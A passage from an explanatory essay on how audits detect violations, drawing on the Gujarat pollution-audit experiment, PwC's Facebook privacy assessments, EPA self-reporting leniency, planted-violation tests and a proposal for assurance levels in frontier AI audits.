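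The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
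- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
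| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of over-limit readings that auditors reported as over the limit (at most) | 35% | 86% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely cleared about 29% of all readings, and the new system cut this by about 80%. The last row is calculated from the other two and is an upper limit, because auditors may also have reported some readings as too high when the colleges found them acceptable.

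Auditors under the old system rarely reported that a factory was very clean. For one air pollutant, 73% of the values they reported were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' values. A regulator could look for this pattern without repeating any measurements, although factories that do only as much as the law requires could also explain some of it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so lack of skill doesn't explain the false reports.

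The experiment measured false reports rather than delays, but the mean-lag formula gives a rough conversion. Suppose a factory is always over the limit and its auditor reports once a year. With a detection probability of 35%, the violation lasts an average of 12 × (1/0.35 − 0.5), or about 28 months, before an auditor reports it. With a probability of 86%, the average is about 8 months. The real difference could be larger, because the formula treats audits as independent, while a factory under the old system could hire the same obliging auditor for up to three years in a row.

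More honest reports also led to cleaner factories. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. (The standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern fits the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

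The researchers introduced the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, so the payments probably had some effect of their own. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a college rechecked one of their factories.

A company could copy much of this by having its board assign the auditors and pay someone else to repeat a fifth of their work. But the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, so both would have missed waste that a factory discharged through a pipe that wasn't on the list.

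### What Facebook's assessor examined

In 2011 Facebook settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The resulting order took effect in 2012 and required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments.

In 2014 and 2015, the political data firm Cambridge Analytica paid a researcher to collect data from Facebook. He gave the firm users' names, locations and "likes" in violation of Facebook's policies, according to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019). The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, alleged that Facebook discovered the misuse in 2015 but for more than two years described it to investors as only a possibility. Facebook paid the $100 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

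| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 and 2015 | The researcher collects the data and transfers it |
| By December 2015 | Facebook knows about the transfer, according to the SEC |
| 11 February 2017 | PwC's two-year assessment period ends |
| 12 April 2017 | PwC reports that Facebook's privacy controls are effective |
| March 2018 | Facebook discloses the incident |

PwC's report therefore came at least 15 months after Facebook knew about the leaks and 11 months before the public did. Ortutay (2018), in *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks*, points out that the heavily redacted report doesn't make clear whether Facebook had told PwC. Either Facebook had told PwC and PwC still approved the controls, or the assessment missed something that people at Facebook already knew.

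What PwC examined helps explain the result. In its *Report of Independent Accountants* (made public in 2018), the firm states that it examined "Management's Assertion", which was Facebook's own statement that it had a comprehensive privacy program, judged against criteria specific to the company. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, the lawyer Gray (2018) argues that such an assessment can be circular, because management asserts that its program is reasonable and the assessor certifies the program based on that assertion. She expects this method to rarely uncover problems that the company has overlooked.

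Google's assessments under a similar order covered seven requirements, including a written privacy program, employees working on it, and a process for assessing risks. The assessor looked for some evidence of each. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* recounts that the FTC sued Google for violating the order less than a year after Google signed it. The FTC acted because the Wall Street Journal had reported that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. PwC, also Google's assessor at the time, had found nothing wrong.

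The assessments did find some problems. PwC found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether phone makers with access to its users' data followed its rules, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which summarized New York Times reporting. PwC's June 2019 report was very different, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The firm could not complete its examination but wrote that it would have found the controls ineffective. Among other failings, Facebook had no properly designed procedure for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders.

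It is more likely that PwC looked harder for the 2019 report, once the FTC and Congress were investigating, than that Facebook's controls had deteriorated in the two years since the previous one. In Gujarat, the same audit firms also reported more violations when they expected someone to check their work. The FTC's chairman later wrote that the agency had "effectively removed" assessors who were not rigorous enough by refusing to approve them again (Communications Daily, *FTC Removed Facebook's Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor*, 2019). This power gives assessors a reason to be careful, but the FTC used it after a public scandal had already shown what the assessment missed.

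Facebook's problem also differed from the one in Gujarat, where auditors had a clear legal limit and reported false readings. PwC may have answered honestly, but it was asked whether Facebook had a privacy program that matched Facebook's own description. Paying PwC from a central fund would not have changed that question.

### Leniency for companies that report themselves

When a company already knows of a violation, as Facebook did, the remaining delay depends on its willingness to disclose it. EPA's self-reporting policy is meant to increase that willingness. Penalties under US environmental laws generally have one part based on the seriousness of the violation and another that recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rule. EPA waives all of the first part if the company meets nine conditions.

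A company that reports its own environmental violation can avoid the part of the penalty based on seriousness if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that it found the violation through a systematic method such as an audit. A company that meets all the other conditions still gets a 75% reduction in that part, according to FedCenter, a website for federal environmental managers. If that part would normally be $100,000, a company that found the violation by accident would pay $25,000, and one that found it through an audit would pay nothing. The discount therefore encourages companies to find violations sooner as well as to report them sooner.

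A deadline that is too short can discourage disclosure. EPA originally gave companies 10 days to disclose a violation. Of the first 274 disclosures, 53 were late, and about half of those met every other condition, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*. In 2000 EPA extended the deadline to 21 days. The 11 extra days seem reasonable if they keep companies from staying silent because they think they have missed their chance.

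It is less clear that the scheme brings in the violations that matter most. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported ones were typically minor, more likely to concern a failure to report and less likely to concern emissions. Companies may be holding back the serious cases, or their audits may be better at finding missing forms than illegal emissions. Either way, a large number of disclosures is weak evidence that companies are finding their serious violations quickly.

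Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves, and found that their compliance and environmental performance improved. Regulators treated the disclosures as a sign of good self-policing and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. Toffel and Short consider this shift justified by the improvement.

The main objection is that companies choose whether to disclose. A new manager who wants to clean up a factory might report its old violations and repair its equipment, but would have made the repairs even without EPA's discount. Fewer inspections can also make a company's record look better, because inspectors then find fewer violations. A drop in toxic accidents would be more convincing if the company doesn't decide which accidents enter the record.

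In an earlier version of the research, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to self-policing had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But they found strong evidence of this only at facilities that already had clean records, and none at those with a history of problems. Disclosure may be a good way to recognize companies that are already careful, but a regulator shouldn't expect leniency to reform the others.

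### Making it safer and more worthwhile to speak up

Leniency for the company does little to help an employee whose manager wants to keep a violation secret. One Volkswagen employee had to disobey supervisors to tell regulators about the software. Gray proposes that the FTC identify and support people who report violations of its orders, which would give the agency a source of information other than management.

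In the earlier example that combined audits, tips and outsiders, tips exposed violations at a rate of 0.04 a month. If better protection or a cash reward doubled that rate, the mean lag would fall from about 8 months to 6. For violations in the auditors' blind spot, it would fall from 20 months to 11.

The doubling is hypothetical. ACFE found shorter durations at organizations with a reporting channel, but that is only a correlation, and it doesn't establish what a reward or a legal protection would add to the channel. Rewards could also lengthen the delay if the payment grows with the penalty, because an employee would then have a reason to wait while the violation gets bigger. Reducing the payment for late reports would help, though it might discourage someone who needed a year to find the courage to report.

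### Planting violations to test the audit

An organization can estimate its detection probability by planting harmless violations in its records and counting how many the auditors find. The economist Rahman proposed a similar test in a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports the change. Duflo and colleagues could repeat pollution readings in Gujarat instead, because pollution already varies.

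Suppose a company plants 20 violations and the auditors find 14. The best estimate of the detection probability is 14/20, or 70%, but because the test is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%. If the true probability were 46%, the auditors would find 14 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88%, they would find 14 or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

| Result of the test | Detection probability (95% interval) | Mean detection lag with quarterly audits |
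|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 found | 46% to 88% | 1.9 to 5.1 months |
| 70 of 100 found | 60% to 79% | 2.3 to 3.5 months |

Even the small test gives good evidence that the mean lag is longer than the 1.5 months a company would expect if its audits caught everything. The company can also use the test to estimate how many real violations its auditors missed. If they found seven during the same audit, there were probably about 7/0.7 = 10 in total, so they missed about three. Using the two ends of the interval gives a total of between 8 and 15. All these estimates assume that real violations are as easy to find as planted ones.

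The six planted violations that the auditors missed are more informative than the 14 they found. The auditors may have missed them by chance, or all six may be of a kind they never look for. To help tell which, the company can leave the six in place for the next audit. If each has a 70% chance of being found, the auditors should find about four, and the chance that they find none is less than one in a thousand. Finding none would be strong evidence that they don't look for violations of this kind.

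This method can test only for violations that people think to plant. If the person who designs the test shares the auditors' misunderstanding of the rule, the audit could catch all 20 planted violations and still miss every real one. It would be sensible to get ideas from people outside the audit unit and from violations at other companies. For example, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their training errors, any AI developer could test its own checks by setting up a few dummy environments that send a model's reasoning to the grader, without training a model on them.

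Somebody outside the audit unit also has to keep a dated list of the planted violations and where each one is. Without it, the company might never remove a planted violation from its records, or a manager caught breaking a rule might claim the violation was part of the test.

### A second team and a longer memory

Planted violations measure how well an audit works, and a second team can find real violations that the audit missed. Gray quotes a security expert who compares two ways of reviewing password security. One reviewer checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while another tries to create an account with a weak password. The second reviewer will find out if the software doesn't enforce the policy. The NSA's reviewers missed this kind of gap when they relied on a description of the alert list.

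The second team should choose its own records and examine them before reading the first team's conclusions. It doesn't have to repeat all of the first team's work. At the 20% rate used in Gujarat, the second team probably won't repeat an auditor's single false reading, but if the auditor files ten, there is an 89% chance that it will repeat at least one. The same sample is much less likely to catch a rare honest mistake.

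An organization that keeps old logs can run a new test on them and find violations that began before anyone thought of the test, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their searches. How long to keep logs depends on how long violations last. If other violations last as long as the frauds in ACFE's study, a company that deletes its logs after a year would, for 44% of its violations, have deleted the earliest logs by the time it found the violation.

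Knowing when a violation began shows who was affected and what change caused it. Old logs can help date the start, but they can also contain private messages, customer data or security secrets, so keeping them all forever is risky. A company could keep the full logs for a short time and a small random sample for much longer. The sample would be enough to date a common violation, though probably not a rare one. The sample must also include the right kind of record. For example, a developer that saved every answer its models gave but not what the graders received could not search for the training errors of 2026.

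### Assurance levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these remedies in a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. They would also choose their own criteria, whereas Facebook's assessors accepted the company's.

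Since audits differ in how much they can establish, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mainly of a particular system, that relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
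| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed the training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI, because the evidence was in the training process rather than the finished model's behavior. An AAL-2 audit would have had a better chance of finding them, but only if someone had thought to read what the graders received.

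The proposal would also have each audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. This stops a company from citing last year's audit as evidence about this year's model, though it doesn't reveal violations. The proposed mix of periodic reviews, reviews after major changes and continuous monitoring is much like the schedule that Gomez and colleagues recommend.

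To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors' income depend less on the companies they audit. Gujarat's central fund is one such model. However, a fund for factory audits could draw on many qualified firms, while Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors are scarce. Many of the proposal's authors work for organizations that assess AI companies or might do so, which gives them relevant experience but also an interest in demand for audits.

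#### Security, secrecy and staff time

Giving outsiders access to a model's internals or a company's security arrangements creates more opportunities for theft and leaks. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. They suggest letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

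For material too sensitive even for that, they suggest that AI could analyze or summarize it for the auditors. This could reintroduce the problem an audit is supposed to solve, because the auditors would again rely on a description. The auditors could test the summaries by planting violations in the underlying material and checking whether the AI mentions them.

Secrecy also limits what the public learns. Under the proposal, the board, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Gray found the public versions of the FTC assessments so heavily redacted and hard to understand that people learned little from them. A published summary should at least include the assurance level, the period covered and which records the auditors examined. Publishing those facts would reveal few secrets, and in Facebook's case it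 would have shown readers how little the clean result meant.

Higher levels of assurance take more staff time. Auditors need engineers to explain the systems and retrieve records, and these are often the engineers who would otherwise be fixing safety problems. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce only some of this work, so they want companies and auditors to focus on the areas where auditing is most useful. A small test with planted violations could help identify those areas. If a company found 19 of 20 planted violations in one area but 5 of 20 in another, it would know to send its auditors to the second area next.
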